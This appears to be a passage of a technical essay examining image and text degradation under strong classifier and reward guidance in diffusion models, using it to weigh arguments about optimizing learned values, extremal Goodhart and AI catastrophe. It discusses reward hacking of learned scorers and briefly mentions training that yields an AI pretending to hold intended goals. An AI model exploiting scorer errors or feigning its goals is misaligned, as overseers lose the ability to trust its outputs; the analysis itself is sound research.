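# What image and text degradation under strong guidance shows about optimizing learned values

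## The claim about learned values and the guided generators cited for it

A guided generator is a machine-learning system that produces images, text or other data while a second signal pushes its output toward a target, such as "a photograph of a dog" or "a picture people will like". In many of these systems, the signal comes from a learned scorer, a trained network that gives each input a numerical rating. The rating might be the probability that an image shows a dog, or a prediction of how much a person would like the image. Users can set the strength of the push. A moderate push usually makes the output fit the request better, but a very strong one often ruins it. Colours turn garish, fine texture disappears, and samples start to look alike.

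Some researchers who worry about advanced AI think strong guidance illustrates a larger problem. An AI system might choose what to do using a learned scorer of outcomes or plans (its learned values), and it would then push toward whatever the scorer rates highly, as guidance does. If strong guidance spoils pictures because hard optimization finds the places where a learned measure is wrong, a system that acts on the world could go wrong in the same way. Others think the comparison fails because good generators do not work by searching for the highest rating. A 2022 exchange about pictures of human faces set out both positions.

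### The faces dispute

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed holes she saw in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. She challenged the thesis that human value is fragile, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended in 2009 with examples of what could go wrong if a single value were left out. He suggested that if a description of what people want omitted boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated again and again.

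Grace answered that such examples show what happens when someone sets a component of value to zero. They offer little evidence about smaller errors, which are what one would expect from a system trained on a large amount of data. Faces are also "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose stops looking like a typical human face, but image generators do not leave out noses. She displayed eight unselected faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of machine-generated portraits, and reported that almost none on the site were blatantly malformed, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, but a network that learns from examples makes other kinds of mistakes.

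Grace also considered the distance, d, between the values people try to train into an AI and the values it ends up with. Humans already differ from one another, so human values fill a region rather than a single point, and an AI whose values fall inside that region need not lead to a worse future than one that other humans control. Safety therefore does not require d = 0. Grace noted that finite training data increase d by making the fit imperfect, and that training might also accidentally produce a system with quite different goals that pretends to hold the intended ones. If developers avoid producing such a system, she thought it plausible that d is very small, and more data would shrink it further. She presented this as a gap in an argument, which somebody might still fill.

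Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he would be impressed when the "maximally facelike image" looks human. He was asking about the image that a learned measure of "faceness" would score highest out of all possible images, rather than the ordinary generator outputs that Grace had looked at. Nobody had shown that this highest-scoring image is a face.

Commenters then argued over which of these is the right thing to look at. One side held that producing faces and rating states of the world must meet different standards. On this view, a generator succeeds if its outputs resemble the training pictures. A scorer used for choosing must meet a harder standard, because the chooser searches for whatever the scorer rates highest, and that search finds the rare inputs it rates highly by mistake. A scorer could be right about all but one in a million options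 and still lead the chooser to the exception. This side therefore considered robustness to optimization much harder to achieve than modelling typical cases.

For example, someone who wants a really good essay doesn't want the one a language model rates most likely, which would be a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated until the space runs out. They want the essay that scores highest on some measure of quality, so the measure has to be reliable for the highest-scoring essays. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) has the same problem. Many such systems use one network to act and a second to rate the actions. If people stop giving the second network new labels, the first can drift toward actions that the second wrongly rates highly.

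The other side replied that this describes an older kind of system. DeepDream, a method from 2015, altered a picture to raise the responses inside an image classifier, and it produced nightmarish images. A diffusion model, the kind behind many later image generators, samples from realistic images that fit a target, so realism matters as much as fit, and it never searches for the highest-scoring image. One commenter noted that even a face generator's most typical output, produced by setting its random input to zero, is a normal face. Another raised the nitpick that the most probable random input need not produce the most probable picture. A planning AI could work the same way, with a generative model supplying realistic futures and a learned scorer making the ones it rates highly more likely to be chosen. The scorer's single top-rated input would not need to be good.

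Two further replies concerned the purpose of the analogy. Some readers defended Grace on the narrow ground that she had argued that learning does not leave out important features, not that face classifiers withstand attack. Others said the worry had always been whether an AI would care about what humans value, not whether it would know. This second complaint matters for what one can learn from images, because a system that stores a model of human values but never uses it to choose puts no optimization pressure on that model, whether or not the model is accurate.

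The website's portraits don't settle much, because StyleGAN, the network that made them, doesn't search for a high rating when it produces a portrait. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from photographs. One commenter predicted that a search for the image the discriminator scores highest as a face would find something horrifying. Another predicted that a generator would start making inhuman pictures if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator against it. Neither prediction was based on an experiment. Guided diffusion models are better evidence because they combine a model of realistic images with a push toward a target, the two things the commenters were arguing about, and have an adjustable setting that controls the balance between them.

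### How a diffusion model draws a sample

Training starts by spoiling pictures on purpose. As Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, set it out, a training picture x₀ becomes a noisy version xₜ by the rule

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and t counts the steps from 1 up to some final T. The coefficient ᾱₜ begins near 1 and shrinks toward 0, so the early versions are almost clean and the last is almost pure noise. A network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise ε that went in.

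Sampling runs the other way. It begins with pure noise and repeats one step until a picture remains:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ) ] + σₜ · z

Here ε̂(xₜ) is the network's prediction of the noise, and z is fresh random noise of size σₜ. The number αₜ measures how much of the picture survives step t of the spoiling process, βₜ is 1 − αₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α's up to step t. Each generation step removes part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise.

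The noise prediction is also a statement about probability. Write s(xₜ) for the gradient of the logarithm of the density of noisy pictures, that is, the direction in which a small change to the picture would make it more probable fastest. This gradient is the score function (the name has nothing to do with a scorer's rating), and it equals −ε̂(xₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) when the prediction is exact. Put that into the sampling step and the square bracket becomes

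xₜ + βₜ · s(xₜ)

Each step moves the picture a short way toward regions where noisy training pictures are common. The process does not end at a local maximum of probability, because the starting noise differs on every run, the usual sampler adds more noise along the way, and the distribution of noisy pictures changes as t falls. With a perfect network and very small steps, each kind of picture is generated as often as it appears in the training data. The distribution that the unguided generator has learned is called its generative prior.

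A diffusion model trained only on faces makes faces because all its training pictures were faces. Nothing in this procedure rates how face-like an image is, and to that extent the people who denied that diffusion models maximize anything were right.

### What guidance adds to each step

Suppose instead that the model has learned from pictures of every kind and a user wants a dog. Classifier guidance brings in a separate network that estimates p(y | xₜ), the probability that the noisy picture xₜ belongs to class y. Bayes' rule says that the density of noisy pictures of class y is proportional to p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and so the gradients add:

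∇ log p(xₜ | y) = s(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The first term pulls toward realistic pictures and the second toward pictures that the classifier takes for dogs. In practice the sampler computes its ordinary step and then shifts the result by

λ · σₜ² · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The multiplier λ is the guidance weight. At λ = 0, the classifier has no influence. At λ = 1 and with small steps, the sampler approximately follows Bayes' rule and produces different kinds of dogs in roughly the same proportions as the prior. Above 1, the sampler gives the classifier's gradient more weight than Bayes' rule does. Reward guidance is the same operation with log p(y | xₜ) replaced by any learned rating r, such as a predicted human preference.

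Classifier-free guidance, or CFG, gets rid of the separate classifier. Engineers train one network to predict the noise both with a condition c, such as a caption, and without it. The sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

ε̂ = ε̂(xₜ) + γ · [ ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ) ]

The guidance weight γ multiplies the difference that the caption makes to the network's prediction. Setting γ = 0 ignores the caption, γ = 1 gives the plain conditional prediction, and any larger value goes past both. If the network predicts 0.10 for a pixel without the caption and 0.14 with it, then γ = 7.5 gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40.

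CFG also has a scorer, but it is implicit. By Bayes' rule, the conditional score function minus the unconditional one equals ∇ log p(c | xₜ), the gradient that a classifier for the caption would supply. If both predictions are exact, using γ times this difference is therefore equivalent to classifier guidance with weight γ. Maleki and Pourmoazemi reach a similar interpretation by treating the noise prediction as locally linear in the condition. Under that assumption, the difference between the two predictions acts as a learned direction toward pictures that fit the caption. But because no separate scorer was trained, there is no rating to compare with what people think of the picture.

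### The reward tilt, and what it does to the dispute

Engineers who use reward guidance have a particular target in mind, the reward tilt:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of a finished picture under the generative prior, and r(x) is its rating. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The tilt takes every picture the prior could produce and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the rating. It is also the answer to an optimization problem. Of all possible distributions, q has the highest value of

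average rating − (1/λ) × (divergence from the prior)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A small λ makes leaving the prior expensive, and a large λ makes it cheap. An actual sampler reaches the tilt only approximately, since it takes a finite number of steps and makes its corrections on noisy intermediate pictures.

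A toy calculation shows the effect of raising λ. Suppose the prior produces a kind of freak image once in a million samples, and the scorer mistakenly rates these images 10 points above all others, which it rates equally. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies their relative probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and they make up about 2% of the output. At λ = 2, the factor is about 485 million and they make up 99.8%. If the prior produces them only once in a trillion samples, they make up 0.05% of the output at λ = 2 but 91% at λ = 3. In general, freak images reach about half the output when λ is around ln(1/f) / Δ, where f is their frequency under the prior and Δ is the error in their rating. A better prior raises this threshold, but removes it only if it gives freak images zero probability.

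Describing the dispute about faceness in terms of λ resolves much of it. The unconditional face generator has λ = 0, so it doesn't use the rating. A general model steered toward faces has some positive λ, so both the rating and the prior affect the result. Soares's maximally facelike image is the limit as λ grows without bound, where only the rating determines the choice among images the prior can produce. So the defenders of diffusion models were right about ordinary settings, and their critics were right about what happens as λ increases. They still disagree about whether an AI with hard things to achieve could keep λ low. The critics say that staying near the prior sacrifices quality for typicality.

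### What strong guidance looks like

High guidance weights degrade images in recognisable ways. Maleki and Pourmoazemi first list oversaturated colour and washed-out texture, since a very large weight can collapse contrast or erase fine detail. Overall brightness can also drift as small shifts in one direction add up over many steps. Guidance toward one attribute can change other features of the scene that the request didn't mention. Raising the weight also makes samples fit the request more closely but differ less from one another, so a hundred images of dogs generated at a high weight are likely to look rather similar.

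Maleki and Pourmoazemi suggest remedies that may hint at the causes of the damage. For saturated colour, they suggest clipping extreme values in the predicted clean picture or rescaling the guidance term to the size of the unconditional prediction. For drifting brightness, they suggest making the guidance term average to zero over the pixels, and for disturbed attributes, changing the guidance weight over the course of sampling. All of these fixes change the sampler without changing the training objective or correcting what a scorer has learned. If such a fix restores the picture, part of the damage probably arose in the arithmetic of large steps. This is weak evidence, because clipping can also hide a symptom whose cause lies elsewhere, and the tutorial gives its fixes as practical advice without measurements.

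### Value fragility and extremal Goodhart

A garish picture of a dog is very different from a worthless future, but a general argument about optimization connects them. In an essay on the fragility of value, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says readers tend to learn from Yudkowsky that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) leads to a horrible or empty outcome. Yudkowsky sometimes extends the point well beyond the example of missing boredom. He imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that if you mutate it, the value of what the resulting AI creates falls quickly.

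The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, and the extremal version concerns the measure's most extreme values. Call the true utility U and the slightly wrong one V. U and V are correlated over the limited range of options that anyone ordinarily considers, but an extreme optimizer searches a vastly larger space, in which they are no longer correlated. Learning that an option has the highest possible V then gives no information about its U. One should therefore expect it to have the U of an option picked at random, which is about zero because a random arrangement of matter has almost no value.

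All the weight rests on the breakdown of the correlation. Carlsmith says himself that the argument is not airtight and that its friends owe a good deal more about when and why the correlation fails. A little algebra shows how much depends on that. Write V = U + E, where E is the scorer's error, and suppose first that U and E are independent, average zero, and follow bell curves. Then the expected true value of an option rated v is

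v · σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_E²)

where σ_U and σ_E are the standard deviations of true value and of error. If errors are half as spread out as true values, the fraction is 0.8, and an option rated 10 is worth 8 on average. The optimizer is a bit disappointed each time, but searching harder still buys more of what people want, without end. Nothing breaks.

The result reverses if only the shape of the errors changes, so that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than equally large true values. The options with the highest ratings then owe them almost entirely to error, and their expected true value falls back toward the average, as extremal Goodhart predicts. The two scorers could be equally accurate on ordinary cases and differ only in the far tail of their errors, where by construction there are few ordinary cases to check. Guided generators are useful evidence because raising the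 guidance weight samples from that tail, and people can look at the results.

### Three strengths of the claim

People cite spoiled images in support of claims that differ widely in strength. The weakest claim is that some learned scorers break under some optimizers, meaning that the rating keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. A spoiled picture alone does not establish even this claim, because one must also show that the rating rose as the picture got worse and that the scorer's errors were responsible. The damage could instead come from oversized sampling steps or from generator errors magnified by a large weight, or the tilt could be doing exactly what its formula prescribes with a scorer that has no errors. The result counts as reward hacking only if the output earns its high rating by exploiting the scorer's errors. This is even harder to show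 with CFG, which has no separate rating to plot.

No one in the dispute over faces denied that a horrifying image can score highly, though. A defender of diffusion models granted that a search against the discriminator would probably find one, but said people don't usually run such searches unless they want something horrifying. So the useful question for images is how soon and how easily scorers fail.

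The tendency claim is that learned scorers usually break once optimization is strong enough. The word "usually" means the claim needs evidence from many scorers, including large ones trained on varied data, and from several kinds of optimizer. Adjusting individual pixels by gradient can exploit flaws that choosing the best of a hundred finished pictures would never reach, so a result about one method does not apply to the other without further work. The claim also needs a definition of "strong enough". In the toy calculation, a single kind of overrated image came to dominate at some λ no matter how rare it was, so if any strength is allowed, the claim is close to true by definition. It becomes interesting when scorers break at a strength that someone has a reason to use.

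Commenters disagreed on this point in 2022. One maintained that more optimization gives better results except in contrived cases, and that scaling up the scorer and the generator together is easy and natural. Another answered that most of the difficulty in aligning AI comes from optimizing for objectives people do not quite want. Researchers could get evidence on this by plotting true quality against the guidance weight for a series of better and better scorers, to see whether the peak stays at the same weight or moves out of the range anyone needs.

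The catastrophe claim is that giving any learned values to a very capable optimizer would lead to catastrophe. It depends on the tendency claim and on several further steps for which generated images give no evidence. One is that the AI chooses by strongly optimizing its learned rating. Grace doubts that a very capable AI has to work this way. She describes "pseudo-agents", which promote a goal in many circumstances but don't take every opportunity to advance it. She argues that if true maximizers do damage whenever a user specifies a goal slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems. Another step is that the AI can bring about the options it overrates. An image generator can set its pixels to any values, but a plan has to work in the world, and some think an unrealistic plan would fail harmlessly.

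The claim also requires the failure to be terrible, whereas a bad picture is merely bad. Grace says she does not know how to describe a utility function that is close enough to a human one to come out of extensive training and yet is disastrous. Her attempts include a slightly different concept of justice, a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy, and an AI that looks at human inaction and concludes that people want everything kept as it is. Only the last, which would have the AI crush efforts to improve things, sounds much like a disaster. Her challenge is stronger against small, evenly spread errors than against a scorer that is nearly right almost everywhere but wildly wrong in a few places that an optimizer can find, which is the situation extremal Goodhart describes.

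The catastrophe claim also requires that nobody notice and correct the failure in time. This plainly doesn't hold for pictures, since a user who dislikes the result turns the guidance weight down. One commenter thought that human judgement would be a poor check on an AI's plans, and that the trouble didn't even require learning errors. The commenter argued that if many perfect human labellers replaced the learned scorer, a strong optimizer would still find worlds that look good to them but aren't. If that is right, the catastrophe claim has support that doesn't depend on the spoiled images, and finding a harmless cause for them would not refute it.

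Finally, the word "any" makes the claim very broad. As Carlsmith states the extremal Goodhart argument, it applies to differences in values of any size, so it should also imply that strongly optimizing other people's values would be ruinous. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, might split into factions with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, each ruinous by the others' standards. Someone who reads a book or falls in love might no longer be fit to decide the future by the standards they held the day before. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to re-examine the premises, and thinks a great many humans with the power to decide the future would do far better than the worthless outcome the argument predicts. If small differences between humans turn out not to be ruinous under strong optimization, that is a clue about how much the differences between humans and various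 sorts of AI matter.

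## Degradation that appears even when the scorer is exactly right

Strong guidance can degrade samples even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Bell curves are enough to show this, because we can assume the scorer is correct and calculate what guidance produces. Some of the change would occur even if we sampled exactly from the reward-tilted distribution at a high guidance weight. The rest occurs because practical samplers don't produce that distribution.

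### A correct rating and a large guidance weight

Let each sample be a single number instead of a picture. The generative prior is the standard bell curve N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and people like a sample better the closer it is to 3. The rating is r(x) = −(x − 3)², and by stipulation it measures exactly what people want. The reward tilt is then proportional to

exp(−x²/2) · exp(−λ(x − 3)²)

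which is another bell curve, with

mean = 6λ / (1 + 2λ) and variance = 1 / (1 + 2λ)

Without guidance, the average rating is −10. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 1/3, and the average rating rises to −1.33. At λ = 10, the mean is 2.86, the variance is 0.048 and the average rating is −0.07. About two in a thousand samples from the prior are 2.86 or higher, compared with half of the samples at λ = 10.

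The samples have become nearly identical and quite unlike the training data. Both are familiar complaints about strong guidance, but nothing has gone wrong here. The samples are closer to what people want, and they vary less because the user chose a weight that puts only a small penalty on leaving the prior.

A rating of single samples cannot measure whether a hundred of them look alike. Even if people also wanted variety, its loss doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, and replacing a flawed scorer of single pictures with a perfect one would not bring it back.

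### Exaggeration under classifier-free guidance

CFG has no separate rating, but a similar calculation works. Suppose samples in general follow N(0, 1), and the samples that match a caption follow N(1, 0.5), where 0.5 is the variance. A natural guess is that CFG with weight γ samples the powered density

p_c(x)^γ · p_u(x)^(1−γ)

where p_c is the density with the caption and p_u the density without it. By Bayes' rule this is a reward tilt: the prior is p_u, the rating is the log probability of the caption given the sample, and λ equals γ. For this pair, the powered density is a bell curve with mean 2γ/(γ + 1) and variance 1/(γ + 1). Its mean is 1 at γ = 1, 1.67 at γ = 5 and 1.90 at γ = 20, and approaches 2 as γ grows.

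Samples that match the caption average 1, but the limit is 2 because the ratio of p_c to p_u, which measures how strongly a value indicates a match, is largest there. A typical sample at γ = 20 is more extreme than about nine in ten of the samples that match the caption. If pictures of parrots tend to be more colourful than other pictures, the same arithmetic would make guided pictures of parrots more colourful than most pictures of parrots, which may be part of why strong guidance makes images garish. The implied classifier is right throughout. A sample at 2 is the most likely to carry the caption, but it isn't typical of what the caption describes.

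### Why CFG does not sample the powered density

In practice, CFG distorts the samples more than this. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) explains why CFG does not sample from the powered density. To end at that density, a diffusion sampler would need, at each noise level, the score function of the powered density with noise added to it. CFG instead combines the score functions of two noisy distributions, which amounts to adding noise first and taking powers afterwards. Reversing the order gives a different distribution, so the usual guarantee that a diffusion sampler reaches its target does not apply.

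Their proof uses two bell curves centred on zero, with variance 2 for the unconditional distribution and 1 for the conditional one, because the sampler's equations can then be solved exactly. At γ = 5, the powered density has variance 0.33. The usual sampler, which adds noise at every step, gives 0.22, and a deterministic sampler gives 0.06. Without guidance, the two samplers would produce the same distribution.

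The same method applied to the caption example gives these results at γ = 5:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Powered density | 1.67 | 0.167 |
| CFG with a sampler that adds noise | 1.94 | 0.111 |
| CFG with a deterministic sampler | 2.33 | 0.031 |

The deterministic sampler goes past 2, the point with the highest implied rating. Exploiting the scorer could not carry samples beyond the point it rates highest, so the overshoot must have another cause. In this example, it comes from the early steps. When a noisy sample retains a fraction a of the original signal, the implied classifier's confidence is highest at 2/a. With half the signal left, guidance therefore pulls samples toward 4. Later steps bring them only part of the way back to 2.

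Bradley and Nakkiran also tested two well-separated clusters, for which the powered density nearly matches the chosen cluster. Both samplers still shifted the mean, and the deterministic one produced a lopsided distribution. In *What does guidance do?* (2024), Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues found that CFG samples the wrong distribution in simple mixtures of bell curves. They showed separately that even tiny estimation errors can do great harm at large weights. In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues proved that, for mixtures whose clusters all have the same shape, guidance raises the classifier's confidence along every sampling path and lowers the diversity of the output.

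An exact formula for the deterministic case comes from Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*. The density that CFG samples equals the powered density multiplied by

exp( −½ · γ(γ − 1) · D(x) )

and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Here D(x) adds up, along the sampling path that ends at x, the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional score functions, giving each moment a weight set by the noise schedule. Samples lose probability if their paths cross regions where the two disagree strongly. The factor γ(γ − 1) is 0 for plain conditional sampling, 20 at γ = 5 and 380 at γ = 20, so the powered density tends to become a worse guide to CFG as the weight rises.

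### What changes in high dimensions

The caption example has one dimension, while a picture has one for every colour value of every pixel. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that the extra dimensions can remove most of the problem. They studied two bell-curve clusters in d dimensions, moved the centres apart in proportion to √d so the clusters stayed separate, and gave the sampler exact score functions. With d = 2, strong guidance pushed samples past the centre of the chosen cluster and squeezed them together. With d = 200, both effects were practically absent, even at γ = 16. The overshoot, relative to the cluster's distance from the origin, shrinks as 1/√d.

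In their explanation, guidance acts mainly early in sampling, when noise hides which cluster a sample will join and CFG moves the sample toward the requested cluster faster. After a fairly sharp transition, the sample's cluster is settled. The unconditional model's prediction then also reflects that cluster, so it agrees with the conditional prediction and CFG has no difference left to amplify. The later steps fill in the details as they would without guidance. Pavasovic and colleagues measured the gap between the two predictions in class-conditional and text-to-image models and found that it rose and then fell, as in their theory.

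This protection comes from distinct classes that the unconditional model can identify partway through sampling. A class label such as "dog" may come close to that. A long caption that specifies colours, positions and lighting probably does not, since the unconditional model cannot predict all those details from a half-formed picture. High dimension alone does not give this protection. With d independent copies of the caption example, the condition gives a little information about every coordinate, and CFG treats each coordinate separately. The deterministic sampler then gives each one mean 2.33 and variance 0.031 at γ = 5, whether d is 1 or a million.

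Real image models also lose some variety. Pavasovic and colleagues tried a version of CFG that concentrates guidance early and fades it out as the two predictions converge. This version raised recall, a measure of how much of the range of real images the samples cover. Recall rose from 0.575 to 0.596 on DiT, an image generator that takes class labels, and from 0.582 to 0.600 on EDM2, a stronger generator of the same kind. These gains are modest, but if the high-dimensional result held exactly, ordinary CFG would have lost no variety to recover.

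### How reward guidance misses its own target

Reward guidance has a related problem, which Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, traced to a specific approximation. Their starting point is a method that would reach the reward tilt exactly. Let τ run from 0, pure noise, to 1, a finished sample, and define

h_τ(x) = average of exp(λ · r(finished sample)), given that the noisy sample at τ is x

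The Doob h-function, h_τ, is the average of e raised to λ times the rating, taken over all the finished pictures that the current noisy one could turn into. A sampler that adds a suitable multiple of the gradient of log h_τ to each step draws samples exactly from the tilted distribution, provided that its noise schedule makes the finished sample independent of the starting noise.

Nobody can compute that average for an image model, because it runs over every possible completion. Engineers draw a few completions, called particles, and average over those. Each particle takes computing time, so they usually keep the number of particles, k, small.

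With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the push is the gradient of λ times one completion's rating. The sampler draws a new completion at each step, so the random variation averages out over many small steps. A bias remains because the sampler follows the average of λr, whereas exact guidance follows the logarithm of the average of exp(λr). In the exact version, completions that already rate well dominate the average, so a gentle push is enough. The one-particle version pushes as though every completion had to reach the best-rated point.

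For a bell-curve prior and a rating of the form −(x − a)², the one-particle push is too strong by a factor of

1 + 2λ · v_τ

where v_τ is the variance of the finished sample given the current noisy one. This variance starts at the full variance of the prior and falls to zero. In the example with a prior of N(0, 1) and a best value of 3, the push at λ = 1 is three times too strong at the start and correct at the end. At λ = 10 it starts out 21 times too strong.

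Dandapanthula and Boffi solved for the resulting distribution. At λ = 1, their formula gives a mean of 3.23 and a variance of 0.135, while the exact tilt has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1/3. At λ = 10, the mean is 3.18 and the variance is about two billionths, compared with 0.048 for the exact tilt. The variance falls exponentially as λ rises, when it should fall only as 1/(1 + 2λ). The mean also lies beyond the best possible value of 3, just as the mean under deterministic CFG lies beyond 2.

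CFG makes a similar substitution. Exact guidance toward the powered density would average p(c | finished sample)^γ over the possible completions. CFG instead averages the probability first, then raises the average to the power γ. The two agree at γ = 1 and generally differ when γ > 1.

Drawing more particles helps slowly. The guided samples with k particles can differ from the one-particle samples by at most a constant times √(log k), so going from eight particles to a million raises this limit only about 2.6 times. A cheaper remedy is to divide the guidance weight by the factor that makes the push too strong:

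λ_τ = λ / (1 + 2λ · v_τ)

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. In the example with λ = 1, the weight starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. For a bell curve with equal variance in every direction, this schedule recovers the tilt exactly with no extra computation. A smaller constant λ does not, because it cannot correct the mean and the variance at the same time. The distributions of real image models are not bell curves, so engineers adjust the variance used in the schedule by hand.

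Dandapanthula and Boffi call this over-concentration "reward hacking", meaning that samples gain rating but lose fidelity to the prior. This definition is broader than exploiting a scorer's errors, and their bell-curve cases have no errors to exploit. At λ = 1, the one-particle samples have an average rating of −0.19, compared with −1.33 for the exact tilt. If the rating measures what people want, these samples are individually better than the tilt's, though they are less varied and less like the training data.

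### Samples that stay in the wrong cluster

One-particle guidance also fails to move samples between distant clusters. Exact guidance includes completions in a distant cluster, and if their ratings are high enough, they dominate h_τ and draw the sample across. One-particle guidance uses a single completion, which usually lands in the cluster the noisy sample is already heading for, so the better cluster has almost no effect on the guidance.

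Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for an extreme case. The prior has two equally common clusters, one on each side of zero, and the rating is 0 for positive numbers and −R for negative ones. The exact tilt gives the positive side a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−λR)), which is over 99% when λR = 5. Guidance from any finite number of particles leaves it at 50%, because the rating has no slope on either side of zero. This example is somewhat unfair to gradient methods. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump, one-particle guidance did favour the better side.

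Best-of-n sampling, which generates n finished samples and keeps the highest-rated one, avoids the problem. If each run ends on the positive side half the time, at least one of n runs does so with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 4 that is 94%, and the simulation gave 93%.

A two-dimensional test combined over-concentration and the failure to change clusters. The prior spread samples evenly over the filled squares of a checkerboard, and the rating was a smooth bump with a maximum of 1. This setting is simple enough to draw exact samples from the tilt for comparison. Dandapanthula and Boffi report the following results at λ = 10, where the covariance trace is the sum of the variances in the two directions and so measures spread:

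| Method | Average rating | Covariance trace |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One-particle guidance | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight-particle guidance | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Here one-particle guidance errs in the opposite direction from its error on the single bell curve. Its samples are too spread out and their ratings are too low, because many stay in squares far from the bump. Best-of-4 overcorrects, and damping brings it back close to the tilt. That agreement partly reflects the choice of settings, since the theory gives no reason to choose n = 4, and best-of-2 comes close without any damping.

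### Tests on an image generator

A more realistic test used FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model. Some of the ratings were simple formulas that cannot be wrong about what they measure. One was blueness, the average blue value of the picture minus the average red and green values. For a prompt about an artist by candlelight, undamped guidance produced a flat blue image without the artist or the candles, while damped guidance produced a very blue image that kept both. With a rating for brightness inside a circle at the top right, undamped guidance brightened a scene but removed the welder in it, and damping kept the welder.

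Dandapanthula and Boffi also used ImageReward, a learned scorer that predicts human preferences. When the prompt described a split scene with a miner above and below ground, the undamped sampler produced a single dramatic picture without the split, while the damped sampler produced images that included it. ImageReward is imperfect, so its errors may have contributed to the undamped result, but damping improved the images without any change to the scorer.

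These comparisons rest on four images per condition, judged by eye, and the sampler differed slightly from the one in the theorems. It rescaled the gradient to a fixed length, guided only five of the 28 steps and skipped the noisiest ones, where the predicted bias is greatest. The damped runs also used weaker guidance overall. At the usual settings, the schedule reduces a nominal λ of 100 to about 33 for most of the run, while the undamped images used 50 or 100. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weaker guidance rather than its better timing.

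Another test asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) rated whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Over 20 images per method, the average probability it gave that the sign was readable was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with one-particle guidance and 0.83 with damping. Dandapanthula and Boffi say that guidance "hacks" the rating here as well, but exploiting a scorer's errors would raise the rating, and here it fell. With so few images, the margins of error for the first two figures overlap slightly, but if the drop is real, the sampler failed to increase the rating it was meant to increase.

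### How much of the damage in practice this can explain

The sampler is a plausible cause of colour saturation. Jiang and Ma used their formula to design a schedule for the CFG weight. The usual noise rate varies about a hundredfold during sampling, so a constant weight concentrates the effect of guidance in the noisiest steps. Their schedule evens out this effect, and it reduced saturation at high weights in three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion without retraining them. This fits the remedies in Maleki and Pourmoazemi's tutorial, which also change only the sampler. However, the result does not isolate the sampler's role, because the schedule also weakens guidance in the least noisy steps to avoid magnifying errors in the learned score function, and that could account for part of the improvement.

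Approximations in a real system can also offset one another. The noise schedule that makes exact reward guidance work is unstable near the start of sampling, so engineers use other schedules. In the bell-curve case, those schedules move the mean too little and leave too much variance, which partly cancels the bias from using few particles. The formula for a single approximation is therefore not enough to predict the damage in a particular image model.

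The diner test suggests a way to separate the causes. The best-rated of 16 unguided pictures had an average probability of 0.904, compared with 0.901 for the best of 16 guided ones. Selecting from unguided pictures therefore reached about the same rating without pushing any picture away from the prior. When that is possible, a high rating does not require the damage seen in guided pictures. The comparison takes a lot of computation when ordinary pictures almost never reach the desired rating, which is when people most want guidance.

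These mechanisms cannot produce every kind of damage. With exact score functions, deterministic CFG samples from the conditional density multiplied by a positive factor, apart from a trace of leftover noise. It can therefore make rare pictures common, but it cannot create pictures that have zero probability under the conditional distribution. If strong guidance produces shapes outside that distribution, the learned score function must be wrong somewhere. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) shows that some such errors are harmless in ordinary sampling and matter only under guidance.

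## Errors in the generator that a large guidance weight amplifies

A trained network only approximates a score function, and CFG relies on two such approximations. The difference between them is the gradient of CFG's implied scorer, so an error in that difference makes the scorer inaccurate.

### The error in one guided step

Suppose the network's conditional output is s_c + e_c and its unconditional output is s_u + e_u, where s_c and s_u are the exact score functions and e_c and e_u are errors. CFG adds the two outputs with weights γ and 1 − γ, so the error in the guided step is

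γe_c + (1 − γ)e_u = e_c + (γ − 1)(e_c − e_u)

The first term is the ordinary error of conditional sampling. The second term contains e_c − e_u, the error in the implied scorer's gradient, and grows in proportion to γ − 1.

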